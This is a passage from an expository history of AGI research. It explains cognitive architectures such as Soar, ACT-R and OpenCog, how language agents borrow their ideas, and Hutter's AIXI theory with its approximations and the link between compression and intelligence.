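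2. Every rule whose conditions match the situation fires, all at the same time. One rule proposes a curve ball, and another proposes a fast ball because the batter is left-handed.
3. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure compares the proposals. If a rule had ranked the curve ball above the fast ball, Soar would select the curve ball and send the command to throw it. No rule ranks them, so Soar reaches an impasse.
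4. Soar automatically creates a subgoal, which is to break the tie. A rule for ties between pitches suggests looking for a relevant memory. The program copies details of the situation into the subgoal one at a time until the left-handed batter and the wind together bring up an earlier game, in which a fast ball led to a home run in the same conditions.
5. Another rule responds to the home run by preferring the other pitch. This breaks the tie, and Soar selects the curve ball and deletes the subgoal.
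6. Soar traces which facts about the original situation contributed to the answer and stores them in a new rule: if the choice is between a curve ball and a fast ball, the batter is left-handed and it is windy, prefer the curve ball.

The next time the pitcher faces this situation, the new rule fires at step 2 and there is no impasse. Soar's developers call this kind of learning chunking. Rosenbloom (2025) recalls in *In Search of Insight* that it grew out of his work on the power law of practice, the finding that people get faster at a task in a regular pattern of large gains at first and smaller ones later. Chunking produces a similar improvement by replacing a long chain of reasoning with a single rule.

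The subgoals also let Soar plan without a separate planning module. If a robot cannot choose between two doors, it can use the subgoal to simulate going through each one and see which brings it closer to its destination. An impasse can also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator but has no rule for carrying it out. In the last case, the subgoal breaks the action into smaller steps, so that moving a block becomes picking it up and putting it down, and picking it up becomes a series of arm and gripper movements.

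But chunking has limits. Lehman and colleagues admit that their pitcher's new rule may be an overgeneralisation, since it rests on one home run. They also describe chunking as essentially deductive, meaning that it recombines knowledge the program already has. It can make a conclusion available faster and in more situations, but the program needs another source for facts that its existing rules do not imply.

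By 2022, Soar's developers had added a semantic memory for facts, an episodic memory that records a snapshot after every decision, and a system for reasoning about images and space. Soar could also learn by adjusting a number attached to each operator according to the rewards that followed. Laird notes that these numbers affect a choice only when the other rules have not settled it. A robot can therefore learn by trial and error the fastest way to approach an object, while a fixed rule prevents it from crashing.

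### ACT-R and the mathematics of memory

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar structure to Soar but a different purpose. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Anderson's group mainly wanted to model people, while Soar's developers mainly wanted to build capable agents. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, divides the mind into modules for perception, movement, goals and factual memory, and associates these with particular regions of the cortex. Each module places a small amount of information in a buffer, and rules respond to the buffers' contents. Only one rule fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds when the model represents a person.

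The buffers hold very little, so an ACT-R model often has to store an intermediate result in long-term memory and retrieve it later. This makes complex reasoning harder than in Soar, whose working memory has no size limit. But it is also more like human thinking, because people lose track of intermediate results too.

Whether ACT-R can retrieve a fact depends on the fact's activation. The basic part of this, the base-level activation B, depends on how often and how recently the model has used the fact:

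B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each past use, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. With this value, each use contributes 1 divided by the square root of the time since it happened. For a fact used 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago,

B = ln(1/√10 + 1/√100) = ln(0.316 + 0.100) ≈ −0.88

The recent use contributes about three times as much as the older one. If the model does not use the fact for another 90 seconds, the two times become 100 and 190 seconds, and B falls to about −1.76.

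A second formula, which appears in the teaching notes *KT Learning Lab 5*, converts activation into the probability of remembering:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − B)/s))

The threshold τ represents how hard the fact is to recall, and s the amount of random noise. If τ is −1 and s is 0.5, the model has a 56 percent chance of recalling the fact at first and an 18 percent chance 90 seconds later.

In these equations, as in human memory, repetition strengthens a memory, and forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. Anderson justified them by arguing that a memory's strength should follow the odds that a person will need it again. Psychologists have used ACT-R to model reaction times, errors and learning curves in many laboratory tasks. The models do not always fit well outside such tasks. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter built a model of people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 parts. Without decay,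 its learning curve matched the human data well for the first four trials, but they had to change the retention equation to make the model forget as people did.

Anderson's group built computer tutors for programming and found that about 500 small rules could describe the difficult skill of writing recursive programs, and that students improved on each rule gradually with practice. Drawing on this work, he claimed in 1996 that intelligence is nothing more than the gradual accumulation and tuning of many such units of knowledge. If he is right, the architecture can be fairly simple, and most of the work of building an AGI is acquiring an enormous number of rules and facts. ACT-R's success in matching human data doesn't show how to acquire them, because researchers usually write a separate model for each experiment.

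### OpenCog and cognitive synergy

Goertzel's OpenCog was the main integrative design of the period, and many of the experts polled a few years later favoured such designs. Soar and ACT-R rely on a few mechanisms, while Goertzel wanted to combine several quite different AI methods working on a shared memory. He and his colleagues released OpenCog as open-source software in 2008, building it partly from code that his company Novamente had written.

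OpenCog's shared memory, called the AtomSpace, is a graph, which is a collection of items with links between them. One item might stand for dogs and another for animals that chase balls, and a link between them would mean that dogs chase balls. Each statement has a strength, which estimates how often it is true, and a confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence for it. The graph also stores plans, goals and learned procedures, so each method can use the others' results.

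OpenCog draws conclusions from these statements with probabilistic logic. Suppose that 80 percent of the animals in a town's shelter are dogs, and that 90 percent of the town's dogs chase balls. To estimate how many of the shelter's animals chase balls, the program also needs to know about the animals that are not dogs. Suppose that dogs make up 30 percent of all the animals in town, and that 40 percent of all the animals chase balls. With A for shelter animals, B for dogs and C for ball-chasers, the deduction rule is

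s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(B→C)) / (1 − s(B))

The first part covers the shelter's dogs:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The second part covers its other animals. Dogs that chase balls make up 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent, of the animals in town. This leaves 13 percent that chase balls and are not dogs, out of the 70 percent that are not dogs:

0.2 × (0.40 − 0.27) / 0.70 ≈ 0.04

The program therefore estimates that about 76 percent of the shelter's animals chase balls. The rule assumes that the shelter's dogs are as likely to chase balls as other dogs. If the shelter mostly takes in old or injured dogs, the estimate will be too high, and the program will need other evidence to correct it.

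OpenCog learns procedures with MOSES, which evolves small programs. MOSES rewrites each program in a standard form so that it wastes less time on programs that look different but do the same thing. It also searches for combinations of features that successful programs share.

A large graph contains too many statements to reason about at once, so OpenCog also has a system for allocating attention, which works like an economy. Each item has an amount of artificial currency that represents its importance. An item earns currency when it helps to achieve a goal, pays rent while it remains in use, and passes some of its currency to related items. The program spends most of its processing time on the items with the most currency and deletes those that have had little for a long time.

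Goertzel's central claim was that these methods would have "cognitive synergy". He argued that when one method gets stuck because the number of possibilities grows too quickly, the others could help. For example, if a logical argument has ten steps and ten statements to choose from at each, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible arguments. If the attention system can reduce the choice to three statements per step, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, remain. Logical reasoning could in turn reject bad programs before MOSES spends time testing them. Soar's developers had a similar idea when they let any of its memories contribute to resolving an impasse.

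The saving in this example is useful only if the attention system keeps the statements that the argument needs, and choosing them well may be about as hard as the original problem. Goertzel gave reasons to expect synergy but had no large working system that demonstrated it. He also thought that most of the benefit would appear only once the parts were working together, so weak results from an incomplete system would not count strongly against the design. He may have been right, but his view made the claim hard to test and gave funders little evidence.

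### NARS and LIDA

Wang's NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is based on the single principle that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge, time or memory and must do as well as it can without them. New evidence can therefore revise any of its beliefs. If NARS has observed four ravens and three were black, its belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 3/4 and a confidence of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. After 99 observations the confidence would be 0.99, and it never reaches 1. NARS also works on many questions at once, gives more time to the urgent ones, and may improve an answer if it has time to return to it. Goertzel's probabilistic logic also attaches two numbers to each statement, but Wang's rules do not follow standard probability theory, because he thinks a system with limited knowledge cannot meet that theory's requirements.

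LIDA, which Stan Franklin led at the University of Memphis, gives attention a central role. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) lists it among the architectures that draw heavily on global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed this theory, in which many unconscious processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and the winner's information is broadcast to all the others. Franklin compared this broadcast to a moment of consciousness. Several times a second, LIDA repeats a cycle in which it interprets the situation, broadcasts the most important part of it, and then learns and chooses an action. Its predecessor, IDA, worked for the US Navy, negotiating with sailors by email to find their next postings.

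### What the systems had demonstrated by about 2013

The most impressive demonstration around 2010 was still TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot for military training exercises that Soar's developers had built between 1992 and 1997. Laird reports that it and a related helicopter program could fly all US tactical air missions in simulation, adapt when a mission or the chain of command changed, and communicate in standard military language. TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 rules and was still the largest Soar system in 2022.

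TacAir-Soar combined flying, tactics, teamwork and communication in real time, so it was good evidence for Newell's view that one architecture can support many skills. It was weaker evidence of generality, because it could fly any mission in its domain only after programmers had given it the relevant knowledge, and that knowledge would not have helped it with unrelated tasks such as cooking a meal or reading a novel.

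Other Soar programs could learn new tasks. Rosie, which Laird's group began in 2011, learns from a person who explains a task in simple English. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, solitaire and sudoku. The instructor explains the goal, the legal moves and any unfamiliar words, so Rosie does not need thousands of examples and can often generalise from a single lesson. It has also learned to deliver objects with a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol a building. Another Soar program from 2011 learned to play Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, by combining rewards with simple models of its opponents.

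ACT-R had the best record in psychology, and researchers also used it to control a robot that worked with people. Goertzel's group had demonstrated less. Its best-known demonstration was a virtual dog that Novamente built in the online world Second Life shortly before OpenCog's release. A user could show the dog a trick, such as fetching a ball, and the program searched for a short procedure that would reproduce it. The user then rewarded or corrected the dog's attempts. By 2013 the group was also using OpenCog to control characters in a simple world made of blocks. These projects tested several parts of the design together, but in small worlds with so few objects and actions that the number of possibilities never grew very large. They therefore could not test whether cognitive synergy would work on problems with many more possibilities, where it was most needed.

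### Knowledge entered by hand

Critics of cognitive architectures pointed out that people had to enter most of the knowledge. An AGI would need much more of it than TacAir-Soar did. If each of 500 occupations took as many rules, programmers would have to write four million, along with everything that people know from ordinary life. The bottleneck is getting the right knowledge into the system rather than storing it. Laird reports that Soar has held tens of millions of rules, facts and episodes in its memories and still responded in real time.

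Faster computers did little to solve Soar's problem with knowledge. Soar agents can already make a decision within the roughly 50 milliseconds that real-time behaviour requires. More speed lets them search a few steps further ahead, but it does not reveal which facts about the world they lack. ACT-R has a smaller problem with knowledge, because its activation equation needs a record of every past use of every fact. Petrov (2006), in *Computationally Efficient Approximation of the Base-Level Learning Equation in ACT-R*, calls the equation a pillar of the theory's success but found that it used a lot of memory and processing time, and proposed an approximation that needs less of both.

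The architects replied that people also acquire much of their knowledge from others, so a system that can take instruction does not need a programmer for every rule. Scott Huffman and Laird described their early system of this kind in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995), and the work continued with Rosie. The architects also pointed out that developers can load facts from existing databases, such as the dictionary-like WordNet, and that chunking and rewards let an agent improve with practice. In 2022 Laird's group proposed that Soar might learn Atari video games with far less practice than neural networks need, by combining general knowledge of games with simple instructions, but that project had only just begun.

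These replies are reasonable but solve only part of the problem. Rosie needs a patient teacher and cannot understand unrestricted English. Databases contain facts but not the many small skills needed to apply them. In Langley's example, John wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. A reader realises without being told that John is threatening her. Langley thinks that the usual architectures could represent the story but would have trouble interpreting it, because each rule requires all its conditions to match, and here the reader has to guess plausibly at the missing ones. He adds that researchers had concentrated on how systems learn to act and had rarely studied how they could learn new categories and the relations among them.

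Langley leaves open whether solving these problems would require new architectures or only more knowledge. Laird is also uncertain. In 2022 he rated Soar on 15 capabilities, most of them from a list that Newell had drawn up in 1990. He gave it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five, and "no" on a sense of self and common sense. He warned that these ratings were too generous, because showing a capability in a few tasks does not prove that it will work in all of them. After 40 years of work, he wrote, he still felt that essential elements were missing. The most important was the ability to start from some basic knowledge and become capable across many tasks without close human guidance.

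### Many architectures and a common model

Researchers kept building new architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found 195 in earlier surveys, online catalogues and other literature, and mentioned an estimate of about 300. They studied the 84 that had a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. These had produced more than 900 projects, and 49 of them were still active. Only a few explicitly aimed at AGI, including Soar, ACT-R, NARS, LIDA and Goertzel's design for OpenCog. Most of the architectures begun since 2000 were hybrids that combine symbols with neural networks or other numerical methods.

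The large number of projects shows that the approach was productive, but also that the field had not converged. Each group had its own assumptions and programming language, which made it hard to compare results or build on another group's work. Even Soar and ACT-R, which are closely related, differ enough that, according to Laird, programs can't be automatically converted from one to the other.

Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, tried to identify what the best-established designs agreed on. They published the result in 2017 and now call it the Common Model of Cognition. It has modules for perception and movement, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and a working memory that connects the other parts. The skill memory selects one action at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. Planning, language and other complex abilities arise from long sequences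 of these steps rather than from modules of their own.

The Common Model combines features of Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, an architecture that Rosenbloom, one of Soar's founders, built after leaving Soar. Soar also took its activation equation from ACT-R, so the three did not develop independently. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a general intelligence must have this structure, though the model is useful as a statement of what one tradition believes.

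### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel's group decided to rebuild OpenCog from scratch because the old system was difficult for newcomers to program and its memory was hard to distribute across many computers. The new version, OpenCog Hyperon, has an AtomSpace that can run across many machines. It also has its own programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the same graph as the system's other knowledge. In principle, a Hyperon program can therefore reason about its own code and rewrite it.

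Goertzel and his colleagues described the design at length in 2023 and released an early version in 2024. They kept probabilistic logic, evolutionary learning and attention allocation, and planned to add neural networks, including language models, as components. A larger and faster AtomSpace removes one practical reason why OpenCog stayed small, but it is not evidence of cognitive synergy, Goertzel's prediction that the components would help one another. The case for synergy is still mainly theoretical, because the project has so far mostly produced designs, tools and small demonstrations.

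### Language models inside an architecture

The ideas behind cognitive architectures have had more influence through large language models (LLMs), which other researchers developed. An LLM is a large neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text. By itself, it keeps no lasting record of what it has done, and it produces text without acting on the world. Since about 2023, programmers have therefore combined LLMs with software that stores memories, chooses which to retrieve, and repeats a cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

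Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a well-known example in 2023, a simulated town with 25 characters. An LLM wrote each character's thoughts and actions, and a separate program recorded the character's experiences. The program chose which memories to give the model by scoring each one on how recent it was, how important it seemed and how relevant it was to the situation. When the researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the characters passed on invitations and several turned up at the right time. The scoring resembles activation in ACT-R, which also combines past use with relevance to the present situation. *pensyve-core 1.2.0*, a software library for retrieving stored memories, uses ACT-R's base-level equation itself.

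In the same year, Theodore Sumers and colleagues made the comparison explicit by describing language agents in Soar's vocabulary, with a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts, experiences and skills, and a decision cycle. The main difference is that an LLM acquires a great deal of common sense and language from its training text, so programmers no longer have to write thousands of rules before the agent can do anything useful. The need to write such rules had held Soar back, and neural networks, rather than work on cognitive architectures, removed most of it.

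Older architectures have features that many language agents lack. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how Soar represents each failure to choose as a particular type of impasse, which starts a new process of reasoning. An LLM will usually produce an answer whether or not it has the necessary knowledge, so the surrounding software needs another way to notice that the agent is stuck. Soar also changes its long-term memory through chunking as soon as it solves a problem. In most language agents, the LLM itself does not change with use, and the agent can only save notes for later.

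Some researchers have tried to get both sets of advantages by connecting an LLM to Soar. In 2022, the Soar group was already studying how to prompt language models for help with learning tasks. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), an LLM turns instructions in ordinary language into Soar rules, so a programmer doesn't have to write them. The test case is the water jug problem, in which the solver must measure out an exact amount of water with jugs of the wrong sizes. Soar can solve it in five decision cycles if it makes the best choice each time. A test on such a small puzzle does not show that an LLM could write a reliable rule set as large as TacAir-Soar's.

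*CogRec* (2025) combines Soar with an LLM to recommend products or other items to users. Soar makes the decision whenever its rules are sufficient. When they are not, it reaches an impasse, and the program sends a description of the impasse to the LLM. Chunking then turns the LLM's advice into a permanent rule, so Soar can handle similar cases without the LLM, and a person can inspect the rule that produced each recommendation. But chunking also turns wrong advice into permanent rules, and Soar may keep applying them without reaching another impasse that would prompt it to look for a better answer.

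## AIXI: a mathematical definition of general intelligence

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), Marcus Hutter described how an agent with unlimited computing power should act if it starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. He later named this agent AIXI. Builders of cognitive architectures, by contrast, had to supply their systems with knowledge.

An infinitely fast computer could play perfect chess by trying every line of play. But *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that such a computer would not help with driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems exactly. Hutter offered AIXI as an exact statement of the problem of intelligence in general.

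### Predicting with every program at once

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, followed by 58. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference known as Occam's razor.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a method of prediction. He considered every program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measured simplicity by the program's length. The weight of a piece of data x is

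ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Tossing coins to choose the bits would produce a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts on average, and ξ(x) is the probability that a program produced this way would print x. To predict the next symbol, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and adds up the weights of the rest.

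Suppose that the data are 010101 and that only three programs fit. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 16/16,384 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s forever | 13 bits | 2/16,384 | 1 |
| Print 010101, then a single 1, then 0s forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |

The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 16/(16 + 2 + 1), or about 84 percent. If the next symbol is 1, the first program is ruled out. The remaining two give a probability of two thirds that the symbol after that is 1 and one third that it is 0.

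Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge on the true probabilities if some program can compute those probabilities. For a fixed sequence, the squared errors add up to at most ½ × ln 2 × K, however long the sequence continues. K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method can give the correct symbol a probability below one half at most about 1,400 times.

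Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's method as a formal solution to all passive prediction problems. A problem is passive if the predictions do not affect what happens next, as in weather forecasting. An agent needs more than a predictor because its actions affect what happens next.

### Choosing an action

AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at time t as

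best action = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over.

- aₜ, oₜ and rₜ are the action, observation and reward at time t, and m is the number of steps that the agent looks ahead.
- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, would have produced everything it has observed so far and would go on to produce the imagined future.
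- rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ is the total reward in that future.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might do, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best reply.
- arg max picks the first action that leads to the highest expected total.

Suppose the agent in the example above can bet on the next symbol, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct bet on 0 and 10 for a correct bet on 1. The expected reward is 0.84 for betting on 0 and about 1.58 for betting on 1, so an agent that looks one step ahead bets on 1, although it assigns 0 a much higher probability. An agent that looks further ahead will also give up some immediate reward to gather information, if it expects the information to bring more reward later.

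### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg, who was Hutter's doctoral student, worked with him to turn the theory into a definition. They describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. A perfect score in a 10-bit environment adds about a thousandth to the total, and a perfect score in a 20-bit environment about a millionth. No agent can do well in every environment, so a high total depends mainly on doing well in the simpler ones. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth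 note an intelligent player will always answer "yes", even if the man, without the player knowing, will shoot anyone who does so on that round.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by this definition. This is unsurprising, because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise essentially the same weighted sum. The weights are also open to dispute, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The people who run a hospital, for example, have no reason to care a thousand times more about an agent's performance in an environment simpler than a hospital.

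Testing a machine with the measure also requires a computable substitute for it. Legg (2011) made a first attempt at one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. By then he was at DeepMind, which he had co-founded.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

No finite computer could run AIXI, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* understated the problem when it said that AIXI would need more computing power than all the matter in the universe could provide. To calculate the weights, the agent has to determine which programs would eventually print its observations. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, others never print anything, and Turing proved that no procedure can always tell them apart. A computer can approach the right weights by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close it is.

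Hutter therefore designed a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t operations per decision. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it checks every possible proof up to a fixed length. It keeps the programs that some proof shows never overestimate the reward they will collect.
2. At each step, it runs all of these programs. Each proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
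3. It takes the action with the highest claim.

In Hutter's sense, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its time limit t and length limit l whose estimates can be proved sound. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l operations. For l = 100 bits, enough for about a dozen typed characters, there are about 10³⁰ programs. Even if each needed only one operation, an exaflop machine would take about 40,000 years to make one decision. The initial proof search normally takes even longer. AIXItl also excludes programs that act well but whose estimates can't be proved sound, probably including most useful software.

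In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of the Lugano institute where Hutter developed AIXI, proposed a different use of proof search, the Gödel machine. This program contains a description of its own code, hardware and goal. It may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, but only after proving that the change will bring more expected reward than continuing to look for a better one. Such proofs are rarely available for useful changes to real software, and nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself on practical problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 kept self-modification but replaced the proofs with tests. A language model proposes changes to a coding agent's code, and the system keeps the variants that work. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

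### What the optimality results establish

Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal but had not proved it. He used two example environments to show why a simple proof was impossible. In one, a first action of 1 leads to the maximum reward forever, and a first action of 0 leads to no reward forever. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent has to choose its first action before it has any information, so it must fail completely in one of them.

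Hutter settled for weaker results. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A similar agent built for a limited class of environments approaches the best possible average reward in all of them, if any single agent can. That usually requires environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. Schmidhuber cited both results in *The New AI* as demonstrations of AIXI's optimality. Hutter was more cautious in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), writing that they were "not yet strong enough to allay all doubts".

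The doubts turned out to be justified. A program's length depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs it, much as a text's length depends on its language. This hardly matters for prediction in the long run, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI.

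They constructed a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights that favours one arbitrary policy, such as always pressing the left button. It puts a very high weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first deviation. The agent's confidence in this environment is 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that pressing any other button will end its rewards permanently. It never learns otherwise, because this environment behaves just like a normal one while the agent presses the left button. The agent therefore keeps pressing it as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

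Legg and Hutter's measure therefore also depends on the reference machine. AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum when another is used for the measure, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Bill Hibbard had already shown in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy, including one of doing nothing, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

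These reference machines are contrived, and an ordinary programming language would probably not produce such extreme behaviour. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which machines are natural. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that extra exploration helps. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The agent in the example would sometimes assume that the other buttons were safe, press one and find that it was. But the same experiment could ruin the agent in an environment where one wrong action really is disastrous.

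### MC-AIXI-CTW: a version that ran

Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI by replacing the two parts that cannot be computed. They replaced AIXI's search through every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a limited number of futures (250 to 25,000 per decision, depending on the game) and concentrates on the most promising actions. They replaced its consideration of every program with context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression that predicts each bit of an observation or reward from the most recent bits, at most 96 in these experiments. The algorithm efficiently combines the predictions of all the decision trees that can be built on those bits, giving more weight to smaller trees.

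The agent began each game without knowing the rules. It learned a model of the game, partly by acting at random, and the researchers then measured its average reward over 5,000 further steps.

| Game | Average reward per step | Steps of experience | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four cells in a row | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Mouse looking for cheese in a maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
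| Tiger behind one of two doors, gold behind the other | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| The same, but the player must stand up before opening a door | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid in which all cells look alike | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Poker with three cards | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

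These scores are at or near the best possible. In the poker game, the best achievable average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. A win at tic-tac-toe earns a reward of 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The agent matched or beat two rival learning algorithms on every game those algorithms could run. A simpler planner using the same learned models did about as well on most games but scored −0.97 on the harder tiger game, which requires planning several steps ahead.

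One algorithm learned eight different games, which was good evidence that AIXI could guide practical work. But the researchers chose the amount of context and the planning horizon separately for each game, and the agent needed half a million moves to master tic-tac-toe against an opponent that played at random.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. An object in a photograph can appear in any position, size or light, and a model that predicts bits from the exact pattern of preceding bits would need a prohibitive amount of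 experience to cover every variation. The researchers were optimistic that richer models and more computing power would help.

### The Hutter Prize

Context tree weighting could serve in an intelligent agent because compression and prediction are closely related. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability p, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. In the earlier example, the likely 0 would take about 0.25 bits and the unlikely 1 about 2.7 bits. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file, and any compressor can also serve as a predictor.

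Hutter used this relationship to propose a measurable goal. In 2006 he offered €50,000 in prizes for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, and in 2020 he increased the fund to €500,000 and the text to one gigabyte. He argued that a program has to predict such a text to compress it very well, and that this eventually requires knowledge of grammar, facts and reasoning. For example, a program can predict the last word of "the capital of France is Paris" much better if it stores that fact. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so contestants cannot hide an encyclopedia inside it. Entries must run in roughly two days on one ordinary processor core, without a graphics chip.

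The record for the larger text fell from about 117 to about 111 megabytes by late 2024. The winning programs combine the predictions of many small models, but they cannot answer questions or hold a conversation, so better compression within the contest's limits has not yet produced anything that most people would call intelligence.

### Language models as compressors

Stronger evidence for Hutter's argument came from much larger systems that were not bound by those limits. An LLM's predictions are probabilities, so an arithmetic coder can use them unchanged. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Veness, tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It compressed the prize's one-gigabyte text to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with about 32 percent for the program gzip and about 11 percent for the prize record. But the model takes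 up about 140 gigabytes, and the prize's rules count that size, so under them the file would have grown to about 140 times its original size. The model's training data also probably included much of Wikipedia.

The results on other kinds of data are harder to explain by memorisation. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it compressed fragments of images to 43 percent of their original size and recorded speech to 16 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the image fragments to 59 percent, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30 percent. The model had evidently learned to pick up patterns from the data it was compressing, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

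Yuzhen Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the link between compression and intelligence more directly. They compared about 30 language models and found that the fewer bits a model needed to encode new text, the higher it scored on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, with a correlation of about −0.95. This fits Hutter's argument. But larger models with more training data tend to do better at both compression and the tests, so the correlation doesn't establish that better compression causes the higher scores.

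Another DeepMind group, led by Jordi Grau-Moya and again including Hutter, tried in 2024 to train networks to imitate Solomonoff's method itself. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal Turing machine and trained networks to predict the output. A network that learned this task perfectly from unlimited data would make Solomonoff's predictions without searching through programs. Larger networks came closer to this ideal, and some of what they learned carried over to other prediction problems, though these problems involved only short artificial sequences.

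### How far language models vindicate the theory

Hutter's prize was based on the view, unusual in 2006, that a program trained only to predict human text would have to acquire knowledge and reasoning. Researchers who wrote Soar's rules by hand had no reason to expect this, but the abilities of language models support Hutter's view.

They support his wider theory much less. The link between prediction and compression comes from Claude Shannon, who in 1951 estimated the information in English by asking people to guess the next letter. The developers of language models took their training objective from this older tradition and their networks from work on speech recognition and translation. They could have built the same systems if nobody had defined AIXI. The prize encouraged contestants to write small programs for a single processor, while language models improved through more weights, data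 and computing power.

Solomonoff's method also assumes that one can consider every program. In practice, a good program is hard to find among an astronomical number of bad ones, and the theory offers little help beyond a preference for short programs. Veness and colleagues listed, as their agent's first limitation, the narrow range of models it could learn. Neural networks later removed much of that limitation, but researchers learned from experiments, not from Hutter's equations, that training could find such good predictors.

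## Hierarchical temporal memory and other designs based on the cortex

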